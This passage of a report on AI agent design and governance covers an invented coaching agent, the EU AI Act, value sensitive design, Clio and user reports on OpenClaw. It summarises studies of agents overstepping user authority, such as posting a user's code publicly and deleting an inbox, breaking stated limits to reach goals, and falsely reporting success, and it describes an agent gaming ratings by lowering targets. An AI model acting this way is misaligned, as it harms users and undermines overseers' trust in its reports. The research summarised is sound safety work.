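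All these methods examine the request, so they would miss the problem in the invented case. A heart patient who asks the coaching agent for a step target is making exactly the kind of request the company built it to answer. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an easier case, in which an assistant meant to answer questions about a clinical research platform's settings receives one about a diagnosis, and the wording shows that the question is out of scope. The coaching agent could pass every off-topic test and still harm the patient, so the company also has to test it with proper requests from people outside its domain.

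Recognising the problem is of little use if the agent keeps acting. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested 12 models in 144 simulated scenarios and found that they strongly tended to do so. Explicit instructions on when to quit made them substantially safer. For the coaching agent, a rule such as "stop setting targets if the user mentions a heart condition" is therefore likely to work better than a general reminder to be careful.

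### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can also take a step its user never authorised while working on its assigned task. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 286 tasks in ten fields, including office work, finance and healthcare. The tasks were expanded from 44 real cases found in news reports, forums, legal documents and research. Each includes the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions lie outside it. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right answer but also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum under the user's name.

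The researchers ran every task in a simulated workplace where the forbidden action was technically possible but there was always a proper way to finish. They tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. In 19.2% of the runs, the agent did something its user had not authorised. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. Among runs in which the agent completed the task, the rate was 19.1%, almost the same as for all runs.

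Agents overstepped at about the same rate overall with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). They overstepped less often when a task contained a malicious instruction (17.6%) than when a matched version contained only ordinary pressures (23.5%). Training against attacks may explain this gap, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and field. However, they did not randomly assign agents to consult the user, so other differences between the runs may explain the gap. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every proposal that went too far. Real people are less reliable. Claude Code's users, for example, approved nearly all permission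 prompts. Consultation is still worth trying, but a company that adds it should measure how carefully its own users answer.

The 19.2% may be higher than the rate in ordinary work, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations that had already caused trouble. It could also be too low, because they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed for each task, and the tasks were short, with a deadline of five minutes. Other evidence suggests that agents can break a stated limit to reach a goal. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) found that eight models kept to their limits in between 34.4% and 86.7% of runs when breaking those limits was the only way to reach the goal.

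Zhang and colleagues left the forbidden actions possible to see whether the agents would restrain themselves. A deployer can instead make many of those actions impossible. An agent that could read a forum but not post there could not have published the code. A mail program without permission to delete could not have emptied Summer Yue's inbox, whatever happened to her instruction to wait. But an agent that is allowed to delete some emails can usually delete the wrong ones, because deciding which emails are unimportant takes judgement that an access list can't express. Permissions work best where the dangerous action is separate from the useful ones, or where the limit can be stated as a number.

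### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, attaches legal duties to what a company writes about its product. Article 3 defines the "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. Instructions, technical documents and sales materials all count as evidence of the intended purpose. The provider, roughly the designer in this report, is the party that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. "Deployer" means much the same in the Act as it does in this report. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

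Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to evaluate the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse throughout the system's life. The provider should first remove or reduce these risks through design where technically feasible, and cannot substitute a warning in the manual for this step. It should then add controls for the risks that remain, and also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

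The duty applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices, and AI for certain uses in listed areas such as employment and education. The office version of the coaching agent is probably not high-risk, but it might become high-risk if employers used step counts to judge their staff. So the company may have no duty under Article 9 to consider heart patients, even though their use of the agent is foreseeable and the most dangerous. The clinic's version could well count as a medical device, because its purpose is to treat patients.

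Under Article 25, a deployer who makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties. The clinic would then have to manage the risks, produce the technical documents and have the system assessed. The original provider must help by supplying documentation, explaining the system's known limitations and how it fails, and giving access for testing. But it does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

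That exception gives the coaching company an incentive to forbid clinical use in one sentence and do nothing more. A clinic that ignored the sentence would take on the provider's duties but lack the company's knowledge of where the agent fails. However, the brochure's promise of "healthier hearts" is also evidence of the intended purpose. If a regulator decided that the company had marketed the agent for heart patients, the clinic would not have changed the agent's purpose, and the duties would remain with the company. The law firm Freshfields similarly reads the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to mean that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

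None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that they were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. If the coaching agent counts as a medical device, the later date would probably apply to the clinic.

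### Whose purpose a general agent serves

These terms suit a product with one main use better than an agent that can do almost anything. The Act recognises "general-purpose AI systems" but still bases a system's intended purpose on what the provider specifies. Lawyers disagree about how this works. DLA Piper (2026) holds that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot decides what it is for, and so may take on the provider's duties. Gowling WLG reads the draft guidelines as requiring the provider to describe the different uses. The uses of a product like Cowork, whose maker encourages people to try unexpected tasks, would be hard to describe without listing most office work.

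*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with examples from recruitment. A company that builds a tool on a general model to filter job applicants has clearly given it a high-risk purpose. The case is less clear if the company gives all staff a general assistant and someone in the personnel department uses it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. If regulators set a low threshold, many ordinary deployers would become providers of high-risk systems. CEE Legal Matters quotes a lawyer who calls the rule a "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without realising it.

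An agent may also drift into a high-risk use without anyone choosing it. Suppose a manager asks a general agent to tidy a folder of job applications, and the agent also ranks the candidates because that seems helpful. Schnurr argues that Article 25 is poorly suited to such cases because it depends on a decision to change the purpose. General systems also lack an initial assessment of an intended purpose to compare the new use with. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading, were among the supporters of the series in which the paper appeared, but the difficulty is apparent from the Act's wording. A company can largely prevent such drift in recruitment by giving its general agent no access to applicants' files, though it must then do that work another way.

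### What limits cost, and the coaching agent's choice

Tight limits also block good uses, such as the ones that led to Cowork. Under the user autonomy framework of the 1990s, a refusal takes away a capability that people may need. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) presents a filter that learns only from proper requests, and warns that such filters may wrongly reject some groups of users more often than others.

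False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when few users are outside the domain. Suppose the coaching agent has 10,000 users in offices, and 200 of them have a medical limit on exercise. The company adds a check for signs of illness, such as a sudden fall in steps or an empty calendar. The check correctly flags 160 (80%) of the people with a limit and wrongly flags 490 (5%) of the other 9,800. About three-quarters of the 650 people flagged are therefore fit, and many are probably on holiday. Stopping the agent for everyone flagged would take a useful product away from 490 healthy people, while only asking them whether a doctor had limited their exercise would take each person a few seconds.

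So the company should let an uncertain sign trigger a question, and let only the answer, or the lack of one, remove a permission. It can also withdraw the dangerous function without shutting down the rest:

| What the agent has on file | Record steps | Book walks the user requests | Set and raise targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has no medical limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No answer, or a limit without a figure | Yes | Yes | No |
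| A limit with a clinician's figure | Yes | Yes | Only up to that figure |

A separate program should store the figure and reject any higher target, so that the limit still holds if it is lost from the agent's memory or the agent learns that higher targets get better ratings.

These rules allow uses the company did not plan. A worker's healthy father can borrow her wristband and use every function, although he is retired and was not in the company's tests. The clinic can use the agent too, but someone there must first obtain a figure for each patient. Doing this for fifty patients is tedious, but it is part of the work a clinic takes on when it uses a product for a new purpose.

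The rules would still fail if a hurried nurse answered for all fifty patients. The company could require each patient to answer on their own phone, which would stop the nurse but exclude patients who don't have one. Or it could hold back the licences when a customer's name or order mentions rehabilitation, and call the clinic first. The call might lose the sale, but it would let the company tell the clinic what it has never tested.

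## Learning from actual use and redesigning after release

The coaching company in the invented case can phone a clinic only if it notices one among its customers. If the clinic had ordered its fifty licences through a general hospital supplier, the company would know nothing about the patients until it looked at how people were using the agent. VSD researchers first concentrated on the period before release, but since about 2020 several have argued that the work should continue for as long as anyone uses the product.

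### Why VSD now extends past release

Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, give a reason to keep checking systems that learn after their release. They imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to pick out returns for closer inspection. To prevent bias, the designers leave out ethnicity, and then postcodes, which can reveal it. The network may still learn to treat a group unfairly, either because its training examples are skewed or because it arrives at a rule that nobody wrote and that inspectors can't easily see. Designers can reduce this risk by making the network optimise for fairness as well as for detected fraud, but a test before release can't cover what the network learns afterwards.

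Umbrello and van de Poel's version of VSD has four phases, which are analysing the context, identifying values, turning those values into design requirements, and building prototypes. The team repeats the phases when use reveals a new problem, and prototyping continues throughout the product's life. Trials start with small mock-ups and grow, much as drug trials do. Umbrello and van de Poel also distinguish values a product should promote, which become criteria to meet as far as possible, from values it must respect, which become limits it may not cross. For the coaching agent, fitness would be a value to promote, and avoiding injury a value to respect.

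Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate their phases with Corona Datenspende, an app that Germany's Robert Koch Institute launched in April 2020. People used it to donate smartwatch data, such as heart rate and sleep patterns, to help the institute track COVID-19. The app was voluntary, but critics pointed out that employers or transport companies could make such an app compulsory, and that people might then turn off their phones to keep their freedom of movement. Designers can solve some privacy problems technically, for example by deleting data after a set time. But they can hardly predict how people will change their behaviour without trying the app on a small scale, and in the emergency the institute released it without such a trial. Umbrello and van de Poel applied their phases to the app only afterwards, so the example illustrates the method but does not show that it would have produced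 a better app.

Digital platforms, such as app stores and ride-hailing services, gave VSD researchers another reason to consider what happens after release. The uses of a platform depend partly on decisions that its users haven't made yet, and on add-ons that other companies haven't thought of. Even complete information at the time of release would not be enough to predict what people will do. The researchers call this ontological uncertainty. Designers often treat unknown uses as epistemic uncertainty instead, meaning a lack of knowledge that more research could remedy.

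Uber hid passengers' names from drivers until they had accepted a ride, to limit discrimination. Ge and colleagues tested ride-hailing services in Boston and found that Uber drivers cancelled accepted rides more than twice as often when the passenger had an African American-sounding name. A careful designer might have predicted this, but the researchers needed real rides to establish that it happened and how often.

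The platform researchers recommend testing each new version with invited users in a closed environment, where they can try whatever they like without harming anyone. After release, the team should keep asking whether the product still serves its values and whether those values are still the right ones. Delay makes the product harder to change because of the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, designers can easily change a technology but don't know its effects, and by the time they do, so many people depend on it that changing it is hard.

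People also need to be able to undo the changes that a system makes to itself. Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, proposes monitoring how an AI system evolves and storing earlier versions, so that people can return to one if the system stops serving the values it was designed for. This would help with the invented coaching agent that learned to lower its targets because low targets earned good ratings. The company could restore the version it released, with the original targets. Restoring an earlier version would not help the clinic, because the company built all of them for offices.

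### When values change

Values can also change while a product stays the same. *Design for value change* (2018) noted that VSD researchers had paid little attention to this and proposed technical features for dealing with it. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding technology-induced value change*, summarises later work with Olya Kudina that treats values as tools for judging moral problems. On this view, a new kind of problem may require a new value or a change to an existing one.

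Sometimes people reinterpret a value for one situation only. When Google tested Glass, its camera glasses, some people disliked having them at the dinner table whether or not they were recording. Existing ideas about information privacy did not fully cover this discomfort, but the discomfort did not change what people generally meant by privacy. In other cases the new interpretation spreads. Early internet culture valued storing everything, until people began to be harmed by it, such as a teacher who lost a job over an old Facebook photo. Around 2014, court cases against Google turned such complaints into a more general "right to be forgotten". A value can also be new, as sustainability was in the 1980s. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives the example of truth and harm prevention, which came to guide decisions about which messages social media platforms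 allow.

A local reinterpretation may require only a new setting, but a change that spreads may require a new product. Designers should also avoid mistaking a value they overlooked for a new one. If the invented clinic's patients say that health means trusting their bodies again, their values have not necessarily changed since the agent's release. Heart patients may always have felt this way, and the company never asked them.

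### Changing the use, the design or the aim

Van de Poel distinguishes intended, embodied and realized value, and describes three feedback loops for when a product's effects differ from its designers' aims. If the design delivers the intended value under proper use, changing how people use it may be enough. If it doesn't, someone has to change the design too. If the cause is a consequence the designers never considered, they may have to revise the intended values, for instance by adding fairness after a system turns out to discriminate.

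At the clinic, the quickest response is to change how the nurses use the agent. They can pause it today, which stops the targets from rising. To keep using it safely, they would have to compare every patient's new target with the cardiologist's limit each morning. At a minute per patient, that takes fifty minutes a day, and someone will eventually miss a patient.

Redesigning the agent is therefore the best option for the clinic, because the agent embodies the value of health only when office workers use it as the company planned. The company needs to make the software enforce the limit each cardiologist sets. If the company refuses to support patients, the clinic should stop using the agent.

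Even a safe limit would not stop physiotherapists from neglecting patients with high step counts, as they did in the value scenario about Ruth. Careful nurses would not correct this either, because nobody has made fair access to care one of the agent's aims. The company and the clinic would have to add that aim, then decide what the step counts should be used for.

Somebody has to discover the mismatch before anyone can choose among these responses. The company might miss it if it looks only at overall figures. If 10,000 office workers feel better and fifty heart patients feel worse, average health among users still rises.

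### Summarising conversations with Clio

One way to find unplanned uses is to have software read what people ask for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study conversations with its model Claude without having staff read them. Clio works in six steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. Ordinary software counts simple facts, such as the number of turns.
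2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups answers with similar numbers.
3. Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A language model examines a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
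6. Clio sorts the groups into broader categories, which analysts can explore on a map.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. It categorized them with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a check on 5,000 real conversations, no group containing private information reached the analysts. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a small company could afford one every week.

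Clio forms its groups from the conversations themselves, so analysts can find uses that nobody thought to look for. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The company had tested it for risks but knew it could not anticipate them all, so it ran Clio on conversations that used the new ability. Other runs revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic as part of a coordinated scheme, though no single conversation broke the rules.

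The method has limits that better models won't remove. It covers what people type, which may not reveal what they intend or do afterwards. Clio is also designed to find patterns across many conversations, so it is a poor way to find a rare event, however serious. If the coaching company ran such a system on its users' messages and required at least 100 accounts per group, the fifty patients could never form a group of their own, even if all of them asked about chest pain. Sampling would make them even harder to find, because a random sample of 1,000 from 10,050 users would include about five of them.

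The results also depend on how researchers word their questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the company has renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let three outside groups design their own studies, each with roughly 250,000 conversations. One group, at Stanford, found that more than half of the conversations involved handing over work that affects other people or is hard to undo, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

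The outside researchers saw only the categories and their sizes, so they could not check whether a badly worded question had put conversations in the wrong categories. They first tried their questions on a public collection of chats that they could read. But people in that collection make more casual and creative requests than Claude's users do, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on conversations with Claude.

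Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains one cause of false findings with a hypothetical question about each user's attitude to running. The model must answer for every conversation, so it might decide that someone who asks for book recommendations dislikes running. Similarly, if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, the model will find something wrong in all of them. Anthropic advises giving the model an option such as "nothing notable".

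The pilot also excluded Anthropic's business customers and anyone using Claude through its developer interface. If the coaching company left out its business customers, it would have almost no data, because employers and clinics buy the licences. Anthropic does study organisations' use in other work, such as its survey of Cowork sessions.

### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal the single serious case that Clio discards. Sharon Maxwell's screenshots were enough to get the chatbot Tessa taken offline within a day. But somebody has to notice the harm, connect it with the product and know whom to tell. If a heart patient collapses during a walk, the emergency doctor will treat her heart and have little reason to ask about the advice she got from her wristband that morning.

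It is also hard to estimate from reports how often an agent causes harm. Ten complaints about the coaching agent could mean that it harms one user in five or one in a thousand, depending on how many people in that position use it. If complaints double, the agent may have become more dangerous, or the company may have sold twice as many licences.

Security advisories, which are public notices of software weaknesses, are more systematic but concern a different kind of problem. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 470 advisories for OpenClaw, the open-source agent that emptied Summer Yue's inbox. Its main conclusion was that each layer of the software determined separately what to trust, with no single policy covering them all. This helps engineers protect the agent from attackers but, as Ma and colleagues point out, doesn't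 show them which problems people have in everyday use.

### What OpenClaw's users reported

In a September 2026 study, Ma and colleagues applied VSD to what people wrote about OpenClaw on Reddit. They collected 1,100,308 posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw or one of its earlier names. After screening, they kept 187,479 in which people described their own use of the agent or attempts to use it.

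The language model GPT-5 mini then searched each post for a passage that showed what mattered to the writer. It labelled the value at stake, the part of the agent involved, and whether the value was met. If the writer described a consequence, such as saved time or a large bill, the model labelled that too. The final sample contained 73,093 posts, of which 44,767 described a consequence.

The model chose from 21 values. Twelve came from Friedman's list of 13, which lost only courtesy. The researchers developed the other nine, including affordability and dependability, from earlier work and from reading 50 posts. They sorted the 21 values into six groups:

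| Group | Values | Posts in which the value was met |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | Autonomy, human welfare, calmness | 77.3% |
| Reviewability | Transparency, meaningful human control, accountability, informed consent | 53.9% |
| Affordable operation | Affordability, resource stewardship, environmental sustainability | 47.9% |
| Dependable operation | Dependability, trust, repairability | 46.9% |
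| Bounded reach | Security, privacy, identity, property ownership, data sovereignty, contextual integrity | 44.4% |
| Equitable access | Universal usability, freedom from bias | 42.8% |

Overall, the value was met in 54.6% of posts. Five values accounted for about 71% of the sample: autonomy, dependability, affordability, resource stewardship and universal usability.

Six people working in pairs reviewed 400 posts to check the coding. Paired reviewers agreed on 82.0% to 98.8% of labels, depending on the type of label, and the model's accuracy against the human labels ranged from 90.0% to 99.4%. Its macro F1, which counts rare labels as much as common ones, ranged from 0.60 to 0.92. The true accuracy is probably somewhat lower, because the reviewers could see the model's labels before they decided and the researchers had used the same 400 posts to write the coding rules. A separate check of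 50 posts found that the screening step missed about a fifth of the first-person accounts.

Ma and colleagues conclude that values fell short more in the conditions users set around the model than in the model itself. These conditions govern what a job may cost, what the agent may access and when it must ask. They call the relationship between a value and the conditions that protect it "value-sensitive delegation". The evidence is strongest for cost. Of the 18 parts of the agent, the value was met least often in the accounting of money and computing resources, at 35.3% of posts. People objected more to unexpected charges than to high prices. One user discovered that the agent was running an expensive model 48 times a day just to check whether it had anything to do.

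A group's rate depends partly on which parts of the agent its members write about, so the researchers also calculated an expected rate for each group:

expected rate = sum over all parts of (share of the group's posts about that part × rate for that part in all posts)

The expected rate for affordable operation was 44.4%, because more than half of its posts concerned the accounting. The actual rate was slightly higher, at 47.9%. So people who cared about affordability were not unusually dissatisfied, given that most of them were writing about the part of OpenClaw that worked worst. The rate for autonomous operation was much higher than the expected 60.3%. The rates for the other four groups were 6.5 to 10.8 percentage points lower than expected.

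Users who wrote about security or privacy mostly worried about the files, passwords and networks they had opened to the agent, and seldom reported an actual loss. One complained that OpenClaw's original settings let anyone who found the computer's internet address take control of the agent. Installation was a separate barrier, and some people gave up before they had a working agent.

The evidence on oversight is more mixed. The value was met in only 29.4% of posts about the work of supervising the agent, compared with 67.7% of posts about how well it did its task. Part of this gap comes from how the categories are defined, since people who write about a burden are usually complaining. Among posts about approval steps and other points of human control, Ma and colleagues found that the value was met in 67.7%, well above the average.

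Users seem to have disliked interruptions more than oversight. They complained that the agent asked again about steps they had already approved, or showed its requests on a machine with no screen. They were happier with a rule set in advance, such as never sending a message without a person's consent, or with a record they could read afterwards.

The model still matters. It was the part people discussed most, appearing in 26.4% of all posts and in a larger share of those about dependability, where fewer than half of the values were met. Some users said that the agent kept planning without acting, or reported success when it had done almost nothing. A spending limit would reduce the cost of such failures but would not improve the agent's work.

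Ma and colleagues propose a spending limit that the agent can't exceed, narrow access that users can widen, approvals that last, a completion test that the user writes beforehand, and easier installation. They did not try these changes, and their data show which things people mentioned together but not whether one caused another. The posts came from early adopters who chose to write about their experiences. The researchers also couldn't tell how many posts came from the same person, so 54.6% is a share of posts, and the share of users who were satisfied is uncertain.

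A satisfied user may also be taking a serious risk. One person was arranging a phone number and a debit card for the agent, which suggests that they liked its autonomy but doesn't show that the arrangement was safe. People affected by someone else's agent are mostly missing from the posts as well. The gym member whose place on a waiting list OpenClaw cancelled may never have learned that an agent was involved, and so may have had nothing to post about.

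### San Francisco's school assignment system

Researchers who already know whom a system affects can ask those people about it, as Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) did in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* for the algorithm that assigned children to state schools in San Francisco. The algorithm took in families' choices, calculated an assignment and stopped, so it was not an autonomous agent. But its design, like an agent's, depended on beliefs about how people would behave, and it worked as built for years while its results moved away from its designers' aims.

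The school district introduced the system in 2011. Children in segregated neighbourhoods had been attending segregated local schools, and the district wanted fairer access and more mixed classrooms. Each family ranked the schools it liked, and the algorithm matched children to places based on these rankings, the number of places, and priorities such as having a sibling at the school.

Economists had designed such algorithms to be strategy-proof, which means that families cannot get a better result by misreporting what they want. Suppose a family prefers school A to school B but ranks B first because it fears that A is too popular. This can't improve the child's chances of a better place, and the child may miss out on a place at A that was available.

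By 2018 the schools had become less diverse, and many were more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them. Parents found the process opaque and unpredictable, and the city's Board of Education voted to replace it. Robertson and colleagues compared the district's policy documents and the economists' theory against interviews with 13 parents, 128 Reddit posts by parents, and application data for 4,594 children due to start kindergarten in 2017.

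They trace the failure to the designers' assumptions that parents would know what they thought of every school and would report it honestly. In practice, learning about the schools took time and contacts that some families lacked, and a long journey could rule out a school however good it was. Many parents also distrusted the system and tried to outguess it, although in the mathematical model they had nothing to gain by doing so.

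Clearer explanations might have changed how parents filled in their lists, but would not have shortened anyone's journey to school. The algorithm's aim was also doubtful. In matching algorithms of this kind, an assignment is ideal if every child gets their first choice. Robertson and colleagues cite Hitzig's objection that a school district may have other goals. If families' first choices divide along the city's neighbourhood lines, the algorithm can give every child their first choice and still produce segregated schools. The redesign therefore had to address the system's purpose as well as how people used it.

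The study cannot show how much of the growing segregation the algorithm caused, because families' circumstances may have changed over the same years. Its interviews also underrepresent the people with the greatest difficulties. Of the 12 parents who gave their details, only one reported a low income, and every household included someone with a university degree. The researchers also used a presentation by the district's African American Parents Advisory Council and the application data, which covered a far wider group. The coaching company would face a similar problem if it interviewed only patients who were well and confident enough to volunteer.

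### Who can act on what users report

San Francisco's board could vote to replace a system that its own district ran. Anthropic could watch how people used Claude Code and build Cowork in response because it controlled the software. In the invented case, by contrast, nobody has both the knowledge and the power to put the agent right:

| Party | What it knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Company | How the agent sets targets, and every wearer's step count | The software, for all customers |
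| Clinic | Each patient's diagnosis and exercise limit | The leaflet, the nurses' checks, and whether to use the agent |
| Patient | Whether a walk brought on chest pain | Whether to take a walk or pause the agent |

If the patient tells only her nurse about the pain, the clinic may treat it as a medical matter and never call the company. If the company sees her step count fall, it may conclude she needs encouragement. A contract could require the clinic to report suspected harm within a day, and the company to warn the clinic before changing how the agent sets targets. Patients also need someone to contact outside the clinic, because they may be reluctant to criticise the people treating them.

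OpenClaw divides responsibility differently. Its users run it on their own computers, often with a model from another company, and set most of the conditions it runs under. Many responded to failures by changing the model or giving the agent less to do. Users can also set up an alert for high spending, as one did, but they can't make the agent act on it. Only the volunteers and companies that maintain the software can fix that, if they learn about the problem and agree that it is theirs to fix.

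A redesign can also harm users for whom the agent already worked. If the coaching company slowed the rise in targets for everyone, heart patients would be safer, but fit office workers might lose interest. The company would do better to let each deployer choose settings for its own users, and then to test the new version on both groups.

### The privacy cost of watching use

The coaching company could ask every wearer to report any diagnosis to find out whether heart patients are using its agent. It would then hold medical information about thousands of office workers, whose employers are its customers. In the invented survey, a third of the workers strongly objected to letting managers see even their step counts. Some people might also refuse to answer or lie, which would make the data less useful.

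Summaries like Clio's expose much less than raw conversations, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to give mathematical guarantees of privacy for free text. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats and found that its summaries can leak private details. Separately, Anthropic had a group at Imperial College London audit the data from its pilot. The group spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed, but it did link one category to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per category substantially.

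Higher minimum group sizes protect people in small groups by hiding those groups, but this also hides any harm specific to them. When Anthropic investigates abuse, it drops the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. This makes serious cases easier to find, but users have to trust those staff and the rules that bind them.

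The coaching company can avoid much of this conflict by collecting less personal information. When a customer buys or renews licences, the company can ask whether any wearers have a medical limit on exercise, without asking for names. The clinic already holds its patients' records and can report the number of suspected injuries without saying who was hurt. Only the agent's monthly health question would reach an office worker whose employer doesn't know about her heart attack, but her answer and her exercise limit can stay on her phone, where the software can check each new target against the limit.
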